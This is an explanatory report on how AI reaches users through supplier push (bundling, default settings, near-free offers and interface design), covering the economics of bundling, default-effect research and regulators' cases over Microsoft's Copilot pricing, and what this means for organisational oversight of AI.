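# Supply-Pushed AI Adoption and Its Effects on Oversight, Accountability and Reversibility

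## What it means for AI adoption to be pushed by suppliers

Two accounting firms of the same size can adopt the same AI assistant in very different ways. At one, the partners wanted help with client letters. They tried three products on old files, asked a lawyer where the clients' data would go, put a manager in charge of the one they chose and signed a one-year contract. The other firm wasn't looking for an assistant, but the vendor of the office suite it already paid for released an update that put an assistant button beside every email. Some staff began using it, and a month later it had drafted many client letters without anyone in charge ever deciding that it should.

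The firm that tested and bought its assistant is an example of *demand-pulled adoption*, in which users look for a technology, judge it worth having and take it up. The firm with the new button is an example of *supply-pushed adoption*, in which a technology reaches users mainly because of what a supplier or rival does, without their having sought it. Suppliers push by bundling, which means selling several products together at one price, and by choosing the default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Rivals push by adopting AI themselves, which prompts other firms to do the same. The firm with the new button never had an *adoption decision*, a point at which someone with authority weighs a technology and accepts or refuses it. Without one, it may be harder to oversee AI, to get rid of it and to establish who answers for it when it goes wrong.

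*Access* means having a feature available, and *use* means working with it. Everyone at the firm with the new button got access on the same morning, but only some of them became users. A supplier can provide access without anyone's agreement, but people normally have to act to use a feature, so a pushed technology can be available everywhere and have very little effect. The exception is a feature that runs by itself, such as one that summarises every meeting unasked, because having access to it is almost the same as using it.

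Most real cases are less clear-cut than these two firms and fall somewhere between push and pull. A salesperson may talk a half-interested manager into a trial, an administrator may turn on a feature that arrived switched off, or a company may renew its office suite partly for the AI and partly because it always renews. The classification also depends on whose choice is counted, since the partners who tested three products chose their assistant while their junior staff simply received it. For questions of oversight, the organisation's choice usually matters more than the individual's because the organisation has the power to review or refuse a system.

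### The older debate about invention

The terms "push" and "pull" come from a debate among economists about what causes invention. *Innovation Driving Industrial Dynamics. Between Incentives and Knowledge* (Cantner and Guerzoni, 2009) distinguishes them by where the impulse to innovate comes from. Under technology push, new ideas come from the technology side as firms invest in know-how. Under demand pull, firms learn from customers' demand where to innovate and how much effort to put into it.

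The American economist Jacob Schmookler made the leading early case that demand drives invention. According to Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982), Schmookler assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and follows profit, so a bigger market attracts more invention. He tested this on patents for capital goods, the machines and equipment that industries use, by comparing the number of patents useful to an industry with the amount that the industry invested. Across as many as 23 industries, for periods between 1936 and 1950, investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, and patents rose roughly in step with it. When Schmookler sorted a different set of patents by the industry that had *produced* the invention, sales accounted for only about 43 percent of the variation. He attributed the difference to some industries having richer scientific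 knowledge to draw on. Scherer retested the idea with patents from 443 corporations and 245 manufacturing industries and found a weaker relationship. Investment accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in capital goods patents, and purchases of materials accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in patents on materials.

The best-known critics of the claim that demand drives innovation are Mowery and Rosenberg (1979). In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, they reviewed the studies that others were citing in debates on government policy and found that these used "demand" so broadly that it included quite different influences. They argued that both push and demand matter, and that the mistake was to look at only one. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, report that Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test,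 under which demand pulls an innovation only where the demand curve, the amount buyers would take at each price, has demonstrably shifted. Evidence that people want something is not enough, because human wants are endless.

In 1982, the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi objected to both demand-pull and technology-push theories of technical progress. According to the STEPS Centre's summary of *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, he thought that demand-pull theories reduce progress to a choice among technologies already on offer, while technology-push theories leave out economic activity. He proposed instead that engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, a view of which problems are worth working on and what a solution looks like. Demand then steers progress within the limits set by knowledge. Dosi and Nelson, in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary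 Processes*, illustrate this with nineteenth-century machine tools. Users wanted tools that cut faster, but higher speeds strained and heated the blades, so inventors had to come up with new blade materials and better cooling.

Few economists now defend demand-pull or technology-push alone. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, rejected the view of innovation as a smooth, linear process, and Godin and Lane (2013), in *Pushes and Pulls*, trace how the demand-pull model gave way to models with many causes. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) still treats push and pull as interacting influences. The evidence for the two is not equally strong, though. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, used purchases between industries and patent citations to track 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012.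 Industries whose suppliers innovated more tended to grow and innovate more themselves, and the study found no support for demand as a driver of either. This supplier-to-customer effect is the closest parallel in this literature to a vendor's update reaching an accounting firm, but the parallel is loose because, as Hötte notes, patents are a poor guide to how technologies spread and who uses them.

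The diffusion, or spread, of an invention can have the opposite cause from the invention itself. High-fructose corn syrup began as a technology push, coming out of medically oriented research on cell metabolism, according to a case history that Chidamber and Kon retell. Yet American industrial buyers had good reason to choose it, since it was cheaper than sugar. The reverse can happen when a vendor builds an assistant because its large customers asked for one, then switches it on for thousands of small customers who did not. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, one of the faults Mowery and Rosenberg found was a focus on diffusion where the subject should have been invention.

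The debate applies only in part to AI adoption, mostly as a set of cautions. Almost anyone who writes emails would like some help with them. If that kind of want counted as demand, every AI feature would be demand-pulled and the distinction would disappear, so the definition above is based on what users did (looked, judged, took up) rather than what they might have liked. Asking people afterwards is also risky. Chidamber and Kon quote a British team led by Langrish, whose members disagreed about where an innovation had originated even when they had the same facts. Managers' survey answers about why their firms adopted AI are no more reliable.

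### How innovations spread

The American sociologist Everett Rogers wrote the standard account of how innovations spread, *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. Its later editions divide an innovation decision into five stages. In the knowledge stage, a person or organisation learns that the innovation exists and roughly how it works. In the persuasion stage, they form an attitude for or against it, and in the decision stage, they adopt or reject it. In the implementation stage, the adopter starts using it. In the confirmation stage, the adopter looks for signs that the choice was right and may reverse it.

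The firm that bought its assistant went through these stages in order, but the firm with the new button started at implementation. Its staff learned what the assistant was by using it, formed opinions of it afterwards, and would reach a decision only if a client complained or a partner happened to ask.

Rogers also sorted decisions by who makes them. In an *optional* decision, each person chooses independently; in a *collective* decision, the group chooses by consensus; and in an *authority* decision, a few people with power or expertise choose for everyone. An employer that buys an AI system and tells staff to use it has made an authority decision. Whoever made that decision works inside the organisation and can answer questions about it. When a vendor switches on a feature through an update, the decision fits none of the three types well. The contract may allow the vendor to change its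 software, but the vendor has no duties to the firm's clients and does not know which letters are delicate.

There is some evidence that who decides inside an organisation matters more than whether a need coincides with a tool. *An Examination of "Push-Pull" Theory Applied to Process Innovation in Knowledge Work* used a survey to study how six new software practices spread through 47 software development groups. The data did not support the theory that innovation is most likely when people recognise a need and a means of meeting it at the same time, but the attitude of top management generally did make a difference. This is one survey, about programming methods that a group had to learn, and an assistant that comes with the email program takes much less effort to adopt.

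The other tool that diffusion research offers is a formula. Frank Bass, who studied marketing, set it out in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven household goods, where it predicted the peak in sales well. Let *F* be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Among those who have not yet done so, the rate of adoption is

*p* + *qF*

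where *p* stands for influence from outside, such as advertising, and *q* for imitation. The rate at which the share itself grows is then (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*), since only the people still without the product can adopt it. Average values from later studies are about 0.03 a year for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. With these numbers, 3 percent of the holdouts adopt per year at launch, and 22 percent per year once half the market has the product. Growth peaks after roughly six years and then slows as the holdouts run short, which gives the familiar S-shaped curve.

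The terms *p* and *q* do not correspond to push and pull, in either order. A firm may imitate because it has learned from a neighbour's good results, which is close to a reasoned choice, or because it fears looking backward, which is push from a rival. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, describes the *q* term as the "pressure" of earlier adopters on imitators, but the formula does not distinguish pressure from information. Bass found that the curve fitted almost all product launches regardless of the sellers' pricing and advertising, so an S-curve of AI adoption is compatible with nearly any mixture of push and pull.

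A more basic mismatch is that the model describes the timing of a first purchase, which already involves some decision. When a vendor adds an assistant to software that a million people have open, they all gain access overnight, so there is no curve of access to fit. Use may still spread gradually, as each person decides what to do with the feature. Anthropologists saw something similar in the spread of customs. *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (Godin, 2013) quotes Bronisław Malinowski's view that diffusion is "always a readaptation", in which the receiving people rework what reaches them.

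### The claim and how it could fail

The argument for worrying about pushed AI is that pushing removes the adoption decision or reduces it to a click on a notice. Organisations usually review a system, name an owner for it and plan how to leave it as part of that decision. Without it, oversight, accountability and reversibility should be weaker later. Oversight here means review before use, plus monitoring and the power to intervene during use. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a system's effects and bear consequences for them. Reversibility is how easily and completely an organisation can undo an adoption, including the resulting changes to skills, data and staffing.

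Any of these steps could fail. For example, if the vendor warns administrators a month before an update and the firm routinely vets software changes, the update will prompt the firm to decide on the new button rather than bypass that decision.

The step from decision to review is probably the weakest, because a firm can buy something without examining it. Dosi and Nelson contrast airlines, which have the technical knowledge to check an aircraft against a long list of precise requirements, with car buyers, whom advertising sways more easily. A small firm choosing an AI assistant is closer to the car buyer. Adoption can also be entirely demand-pulled without anyone in authority deciding on it, as when an employee finds a chatbot at home, likes it and quietly starts using it on client work. If such use turns out to be as badly overseen as the button in the office suite, the problem is that the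 firm never decided to adopt the tool, and supplier push is only one way that can happen.

An AI feature can be reviewed even if the customer never decided to adopt it. The vendor may have tested it more thoroughly than any customer could, the law may require checks regardless of who chose the system, and the manager responsible for the office suite may also be responsible for features added to it. A feature that can be switched off could well be easier to remove than a system that a firm chose and then spent a year building its work around.

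The claim would be seriously weakened if organisations reviewed pushed systems as often and as carefully as chosen ones, or if pushed systems were as likely to have owners and to be easy to stop using. It would also fail, though less visibly, if a gap existed but disappeared when comparing systems of the same kind. Organisations review high-risk systems more than low-risk ones, and a hospital is more likely to seek out and buy a diagnostic system than to find one in an update. Suppose, with invented figures, that organisations review 80 percent of high-risk systems and 20 percent of low-risk ones, however the systems arrived, and that 90 percent of pushed systems are low-risk, compared with 50 percent of chosen ones. Organisations would then review 26 percent of pushed systems and 50 percent of chosen ones, even though the way a system arrived had no effect on whether it was reviewed.

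Usefulness distorts the comparison in the other direction. People tend to choose systems that help them and then build their work around them, so these systems are hard to give up partly because they are good. A raw comparison could therefore make chosen AI look harder to remove and hide a real effect of pushing. A fair test has to compare systems that are equally useful and equally risky. The best evidence would come from a single feature that suppliers delivered switched on to some organisations and switched off to others, for reasons unrelated to how careful those organisations already were.

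## How selling AI inside other software spreads it

A software company can sell a new AI assistant as a separate product, in which case each customer decides whether it is worth the price. The company can also bundle the assistant with a product that customers already pay for. Economists call this tying if customers cannot buy one without the other. Bundling brings the assistant to people who would never have bought it, and they can decide only whether to keep the original product.

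### Why sellers bundle

In *United States v. Loew's Inc.: A Note on Block-Booking*, the American economist George Stigler (1963) showed the flaw in one explanation, that sellers use a popular product to force an unpopular one on their customers. Film distributors had been licensing films to television stations only in packages, and the US Supreme Court had recently ruled against them. Stigler pointed out that a station will pay only so much for a good film. Adding a worthless film does not raise that limit, so the distributor gains nothing by forcing the station to take it.

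Bundling earns sellers more when buyers differ in how much they value each product. In Stigler's example, one buyer would pay $8,000 for *Gone with the Wind* and $2,500 for a minor comedy, while another would pay $7,000 and $3,000. A distributor that charges both buyers the same prices can sell the films separately for $7,000 and $2,500, which brings in $19,000 in total. The buyers value the pair at $10,500 and $10,000, so selling the films together for $10,000 to each buyer brings in $20,000.

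The same reasoning applies to an office suite and an AI add-on. Suppose that three customers would pay at most these amounts:

| Customer | Office suite | AI add-on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Teacher | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Student | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Suppose also that an extra user costs the seller nothing. If the seller prices the products separately, the most profitable price for the suite is 60, which all three customers pay, and the most profitable price for the AI is 40, which only the teacher and the student pay. Revenue is then 180 + 80 = 260, while a bundle priced at 120 brings in 360 and gives all three customers the AI. The lawyer now has the AI, which is worth 20 to them, though they wouldn't buy it at 40. But the customers are worse off overall, because under separate pricing they paid 80 less in total than their purchases were worth to them, and with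 the bundle they pay the full value.

The result depends on the fact that the lawyer values the suite most and the AI least. If the lawyer valued the AI at 60 and the student valued it at 20, the seller could make at most 240 from a bundle, compared with 260 from selling the suite and the AI separately.

This matters less when a bundle contains many products. In *Bundling Information Goods*, Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson (1999) studied products that cost almost nothing to copy, such as software and online articles. Suppose a seller offers 100 features, each worth between nothing and $1 to a given customer, with every value equally likely and unrelated to the others. If the seller prices each feature separately, the best price is 50 cents. Half the customers buy each feature, so the seller earns $25 per customer. Over the whole collection, however, each customer's high and low values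 largely cancel out, and nearly everyone values it at between $44 and $56. If the seller charges $45 for the whole collection, about 96 percent of customers buy it, and the seller earns about $43 per customer. A seller with a large suite therefore has good reason to add another feature, even one that many customers do not care about.

This only works if features are cheap to supply. If each of the 100 features cost 50 cents per customer, supplying the bundle would cost about as much as customers would pay for it. AI costs more to supply than most software because every answer uses computing power.

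Suppose that the AI in the three-customer example costs 30 per user to provide. If the seller prices it separately, its best option is now to charge 60 for the AI and sell it only to the student, for a total profit of 210. The bundle still earns more (360 − 90 = 270), but it gives the lawyer a feature that costs 30 to provide and is worth only 20 to them. William Adams and Janet Yellen (1976) identified this kind of waste in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*. They also showed that a seller can often do better with *mixed bundling*, offering the bundle alongside separate products. If the seller adds a suite-only plan at 100, or slightly less so that the lawyer clearly prefers it, the lawyer takes it and the other two keep the bundle. Profit rises to 280, and nobody has a feature that costs more to provide than it is worth to them.

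### Why a seller might hide the cheaper plan

The seller in this example has reason to advertise the suite-only plan only because the lawyer's AI costs 30 to provide. A feature that nobody uses costs almost nothing to serve. If the lawyer would pay 20 to have the AI available but never opens it, the bundle alone earns 360 − 60 = 300, and offering the suite-only plan would cut this back to 280.

Existing subscribers often value their software at more than they pay for it, which makes hiding the plan even more attractive. Suppose there are two more customers, a novelist who values the suite at 150 and a retiree who values it at 110. Neither wants the AI or will use it, so neither adds to its cost.

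| What the seller does | Novelist pays | Retiree pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers only the bundle, at 120 | 120 | 0 (cancels) | 120 |
| Advertises a suite-only plan at 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Shows the suite-only plan only to people who are cancelling | 120 | 100 | 220 |

The seller earns most by keeping the cheaper plan but showing it only to people about to leave. The novelist then pays 20 more for a feature they never use, and the seller can count them as a customer with AI. The tactic stops working if the novelist hears about the cheaper plan from the retiree, and it may also be illegal if the seller's messages imply that no such plan exists.

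### Shutting out rivals, and the case for bundling

Michael Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) describes an exception to Stigler's point that forcing customers to take a second product earns nothing by itself. Suppose a firm has a monopoly on office suites but competes with a rival in AI assistants. If it sells the two separately, it loses only the profit on an assistant when a customer prefers the rival's. If it ties them, it loses the suite sale as well, so it cuts its price further to keep the customer. The rival then earns less, and if it has large fixed costs, it may close or never enter the market.

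Whinston's result holds only if the firm commits to the tie, for example by building the assistant into the product. A price war hurts the firm too, so without that commitment a rival might wait for it to abandon the tie. The argument is also weaker if the assistant works only with the suite, because a good assistant from a rival then makes the suite more valuable and the firm can charge more for it.

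Tying can also protect the original monopoly. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries*, considered a rival that starts by selling an add-on and might later build a competitor to the main product. Tying deprives the rival of the early sales that would make building that competitor worthwhile. They had in mind Microsoft's treatment of the web browser Netscape, which might have grown into an alternative to Windows. Similarly, an AI assistant that drafts and edits documents could develop into a replacement for the word processor.

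Barry Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, studied a firm that is strong in two markets and faces a newcomer with only one product. If the firm bundles its two products, customers who want both find the bundle a better deal, so the newcomer is left with those who mainly want the one it sells. The firm can do this without pricing below cost. For AI, the effect is strongest after a customer has renewed a software suite that includes an assistant. An equally good assistant from a rival then adds nothing for that customer, and a better one is worth only the improvement.

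These models are all theoretical. They show that bundling can shut out rivals under certain conditions, but not that AI bundles have done so. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users as a standalone product while Microsoft and Google were building assistants into their office software.

Bundling has ordinary advantages too. Customers have one price and one bill, and the seller does not have to sell them the assistant separately. An assistant built into a suite can work on the open document, so the user does not have to copy text into another program. A single seller of two products that people use together may also charge less in total than two separate monopolists would, because each monopolist would set its profit margin without considering the other's sales. Firms bundle even where they face strong competition. David Evans and Michael Salinger (2005), in *Why Do Firms Bundle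 and Tie?*, give the example of cold remedies that combine several drugs in one tablet, which saves on packaging and distribution.

These are good reasons to offer a bundle, but weaker reasons to refuse to sell the suite without AI. In the three-customer example, customers who wanted the bundle still got all its advantages when the suite-only plan was available. The best argument against such a plan is that maintaining two versions of a product costs money, and this matters most when few people want the older version.

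### Copilot in Microsoft 365

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia for Microsoft 365, a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. It also announced that the Personal plan would go from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers would pay the higher prices from their next renewal.

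On 27 October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. The case covers about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. Microsoft told them about the change in a blog post and two emails. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that described the court filing, Microsoft sent the first email at least 30 days before renewal and the second seven days before. The ACCC alleges that these messages gave subscribers the impression that their only options were to pay the higher price for a plan with Copilot or to cancel.

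Subscribers could also move to a "Classic" plan, with the same features as their existing plan, but without Copilot and at the old price. To find it, they had to go to their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the Classic plan to keep more people on the more expensive one. In its court documents, quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, the regulator argued that this "minimised the number of consumers opting out". The ACCC learned of the plan partly from consumers who had come across it while cancelling.

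On 6 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) apologised, saying that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI and that it "fell short" of its standards. It emailed subscribers offering to refund the price difference, backdated to their first renewal after 30 November 2024, if they switched to Classic by the end of 2025. The share who accepted would roughly indicate how many had not wanted Copilot at the new price, but would probably be an underestimate because anyone who ignored the email stayed on the more expensive plan. The law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that the refund was not part of a settlement and that the ACCC was still seeking penalties.

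Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) describes the defence Microsoft has since filed. Microsoft accepts that it raised the prices, that it sent emails worded as the ACCC alleges, and that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned Classic. But it argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, so adding Copilot was a normal part of the service and not the insertion of a separate product. It describes Classic as a "retention offer", a temporary plan without new AI features for people who had already begun to cancel, and says the cancellation page was the right place for it. It also notes that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that another blog post, in January 2025, did mention Classic. It says its Australian subsidiary was only a reseller and should not be liable for messages the parent company wrote.

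In the example above, the seller makes the retiree a retention offer. The example shows that such an offer can be profitable, but not why Microsoft made its offer. Many companies offer discounts to departing customers without advertising them to everyone else. The ACCC argues that Microsoft's case is different because its emails set out subscribers' options but left one out. Maddocks, a law firm, expects Microsoft to have difficulty with its defence because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary consumer, and a later blog post does not necessarily correct that impression. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported.

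If all 2.7 million subscribers were on annual plans and renewed at the new price, they would pay between A$108 million and A$135 million more per year, depending on how many had each plan. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach and, if the court cannot work out the benefit, 30 percent of the company's adjusted turnover during the period.

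*Peters v Microsoft Corporation*, a private suit that the same court dismissed in 2026, has no bearing on this case. It also involved emails and a claim of misleading conduct, but the emails were between Microsoft and a man who had contacted it about an idea for browser security (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*).

Microsoft added Copilot to British subscribers' Microsoft 365 plans in January 2025, at no extra charge until the plans renewed. It then moved subscribers to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. The annual Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99, compared with £59.99 for Classic, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 27 July 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, opened an investigation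 into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading. The CMA has made no finding and will give its next update by the end of 2026, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft said it was reviewing the concerns and intended to cooperate, PYMNTS reports.

The British case is at a much earlier stage than the Australian one, but the CMA can now decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its global turnover, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The CMA is also investigating Microsoft's power in business software. That investigation covers bundling and default settings and has a final deadline of 13 February 2027.

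Italy has a similar case. In June, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft gave subscribers inadequate, fragmented information and placed them on a more expensive plan by default. It is also considering whether this was an "aggressive" practice, meaning one that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice. Microsoft said it was committed to complying with Italian consumer law and would cooperate (Calatayud, 2026, *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*).

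All three cases are about household subscriptions, and the ACCC states that its case does not cover business plans. They are therefore evidence of how bundling gives people access to AI they did not seek, but little evidence of how well organisations oversee it. They also show that a price rise can draw attention to a bundle that the seller wants to go unnoticed. An email about a 45 percent increase gives a subscriber a reason to stop and decide whether to accept the bundle, while a free feature such as Meta's assistant in WhatsApp gives no such reason.

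### Gemini in Google Workspace

In January 2025, Google made a similar change to Google Workspace, its business software suite that includes Gmail, Docs and video meetings. Until then, a business that wanted Google's Gemini assistant in Workspace had to buy an add-on, which started at $20 per user per month. Google stopped selling the add-on and included Gemini in its Business and Enterprise plans. It raised the price of the Business Standard plan from $12 to $14 per user per month on an annual contract.

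The effect on customers depended on whether they had already chosen to buy the Gemini add-on. Businesses that had bought it for all their staff saw their bill fall from $32 to $14 per user, so they got a discount on demand-pulled AI. For businesses that had considered Gemini and turned it down, the AI was supply-pushed: they now received it anyway and paid 17 percent more. Administrators could switch off many of the AI features, but this did not bring back the old price.

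Google might prefer this arrangement because it could earn more. If a tenth of users had the $20 add-on, it brought in an average of $2 per user, the same as the price rise. If fewer had it, Google would earn more by charging everyone $2 more, provided that few customers left and that serving the new users cost little. Serving them costs less if many of them hardly use Gemini.

An extra $2 per user a month is also unlikely to prompt a review. A $20 add-on would cost a firm with 50 employees $12,000 a year, and someone would probably have to justify the expense. The price rise costs the same firm $1,200 a year and is part of a renewal it was going to approve anyway.

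### Near-free AI for the US government

Suppliers can also make AI easy to adopt by charging almost nothing for it. In 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced several such offers under its OneGov programme. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to agencies for $1 each for a year, and Anthropic also charged $1 for its Claude models. Google offered Gemini for Government for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

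An agency can accept any of these offers without buying anything else, so they are not bundles. Microsoft's offer was closer to a bundle because it gave agencies up to 12 months of Copilot at no extra cost if they already subscribed to G5, its top office suite for government.

An agency has to sign up for any of these offers, so it decides to adopt the AI, which the Australian household subscribers did not really do. The low price makes that decision easier to take lightly. An agency that plans to spend millions on software normally has to find the money, explain what it is for and compare suppliers, but a $1 purchase needs little explanation. Federal agencies must still assess the security of cloud software, whatever it costs. But an agency does not have to consider whether the AI is worth paying for until the offer ends, and by then staff may have worked with it for a year.

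## How default settings decide who has AI and who uses it

A customer's software plan may include an AI feature that is not turned on. The vendor decides whether the feature is on or off by default, and many people never change the setting. The feature is *opt-in* if users have to turn it on and *opt-out* if it is on until they turn it off.

### Who has a feature only because of its default

Users turn on an opt-in feature if its value to them, *v*, is greater than the effort of finding it and turning it on, *e*. They keep an opt-out feature unless they dislike it enough to make the effort of turning it off, *r*. Since *v* is negative for users who would rather not have the feature, this means they keep it if *v* ≥ −*r*. Users for whom −*r* ≤ *v* ≤ *e* therefore have the feature only if it is on by default.

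Suppose 100 users value a feature at amounts spread evenly from −$50 to +$50 a year, and each would pay $10 to avoid the effort of enabling it.

| Cost of turning it off | Users if off by default | Users if on by default | Users who have it only because of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| $10 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| $30 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| No off switch | 40 | 100 | 60 |

If turning the feature off costs nothing, the default adds only ten people, who like it a little but wouldn't have bothered to turn it on. Raising the cost of turning it off adds only people who would rather not have it. When turning it off costs $10, the first ten people gain an average of $5 each and ten others lose an average of $5 each. At $30, the first ten still gain $50 in total, but thirty others lose a total of $450.

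The default matters more when most people hardly care whether they have the feature. If 80 of the 100 users valued it at between −$10 and $10, the default would determine whether each of those 80 had it, even if enabling or refusing it cost only $10.

The default also matters more when people never think about their settings, because they keep a feature however much they dislike it. If both costs were $10 and 34 of the original 100 users ignored their settings, whatever their opinion of the feature, the number who had it only because of the default would rise from 20 to 47.

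### Why people keep defaults

Psychologists and economists give three main explanations for default effects. Changing a setting takes effort, people may read the default as a recommendation, and they may treat what they already have as the baseline, so giving it up feels like a loss.

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) examines a large American company where employees had to sign up for the workplace savings plan. From April 1998, the company enrolled new hires automatically and put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, but let them leave or change these settings at any time. After three to fifteen months in the job, 86 percent of these new hires were saving, compared with 37 percent of people hired the year before, at the same stage. The company had also abolished a one-year wait to join the plan, but this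 seems to have made little difference. Among employees who still had to sign up, about 49 percent joined whether or not they had faced the full wait.

The default also affected how people saved. Madrian and Shea found that 61 percent of the new hires kept both the 3 percent rate and the money market fund, a combination that only 1 percent of earlier employees had chosen. They attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Among those who saved, the average contribution fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay.

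Averaged over all employees, including those who saved nothing, contributions still rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay. But the earlier hires kept signing up, and by their second year they averaged about 3.5 percent. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a passage from the study that mentions simulations in which automatic enrolment lowered total savings after a few years. A default can therefore have a large effect on who takes part but a much smaller effect, or even the opposite effect, on the result that matters. A vendor that turns on an AI note-taker usually also sets who receives the notes and how long the system keeps them, and users may well leave those settings alone too.

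*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where people chose between yes and no. The results varied widely. Ten showed no clear effect, and two showed people moving away from the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) contrasted this variation with earlier descriptions of default effects as "law-like".

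An average like this will be too high if studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished. But when Jachimowicz and colleagues adjusted for missing studies, their estimate rose to 0.80, which would mean that the missing studies had found large effects. They advise caution because one of their checks for bias is unreliable when results vary this much. The 27-point figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular AI feature.

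To compare the three explanations, two people rated how strongly each study's design brought each one into play. Defaults that looked like recommendations or like the status quo had larger effects, while ease made no clear difference. But few of the studies made refusal really difficult, as Chile did when it required people to submit a notarised statement, instead of ticking a box, to opt out of organ donation.

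Experiments that test why people keep default settings suggest that effort is part of the reason. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 percent to whatever they saved. The researchers attribute this largely to the mental effort of thinking through the options and a tendency to put off small inconveniences, even when accepting them now would bring larger benefits later. If the same holds for software, a one-click off switch removes only part of the effort of refusing AI, because users still have to work out what the feature does and whether they want it.

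*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested the effect of a default separately from the effect of making the alternative harder to choose. In an experiment that steered people towards refusing cookies, the default cut the odds of consent by about half, and making consent harder to reach cut them by about 60 percent. People for whom consent was harder to reach reported slightly *more* control over their choice. Asking users whether they feel in control of an AI feature may therefore not reveal that someone has made the feature hard to refuse.

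### Inertia and preference in web search

When people keep a default, it's hard to tell whether they like it or have simply never changed it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues designed an experiment to find out in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They recruited American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google, and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final analysis covered 1,461 people.

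The researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2 percent switched to Microsoft's Bing. The researchers offered a second group $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone. In that group, 81 percent accepted, and two months later those who had switched still did 46 percent of their searches on Bing. In an exit survey of those who had stayed with Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

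Another group received money to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine, with instructions for switching back. Bing's share among everyone who received an offer settled at 22 percent in this group, compared with 40 percent in the group that the researchers left alone. The gap measures inertia only roughly, because the offers also differed in length and, for some people, in price.

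From these results, the researchers estimated that the cost of switching was negligible but that 34 percent of users (the figure used in the example above) never reconsider their default. They also estimated that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points and leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would stay with a search engine they liked much less.

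The experiment shows why continued use of a pushed AI feature is weak evidence that people want it. It also shows why we can't assume they don't want it, since many Google users came to prefer Bing only after being paid to try it. People may likewise never try an opt-in AI feature that they would have liked. The participants were paid survey-takers using their own computers, and Allcott and colleagues note that excluding employer-managed computers may lead the study to understate how hard it is to escape a default set by an institution.

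### How software makers present AI features

Companies have more options than setting an AI feature to on or off. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of generative AI features newly added to 53 existing programs and apps, over four months starting in September 2024.

Many of the designs make AI easier to find. In Notion, a note-taking program, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, the menu bar and pop-up hints, and whenever a user selected text.

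Other designs displace functions that people already use. People had used WhatsApp's search bar to find contacts and conversations, but it now also sent questions to Meta's AI. Qwant, a search engine, put its ordinary results below a large AI answer. In Notion, the space bar opened the AI, which made it easy to start by accident, while other commands required a slash. Designs like these add a little effort every time someone does something without AI, so people cannot avoid that effort by refusing once.

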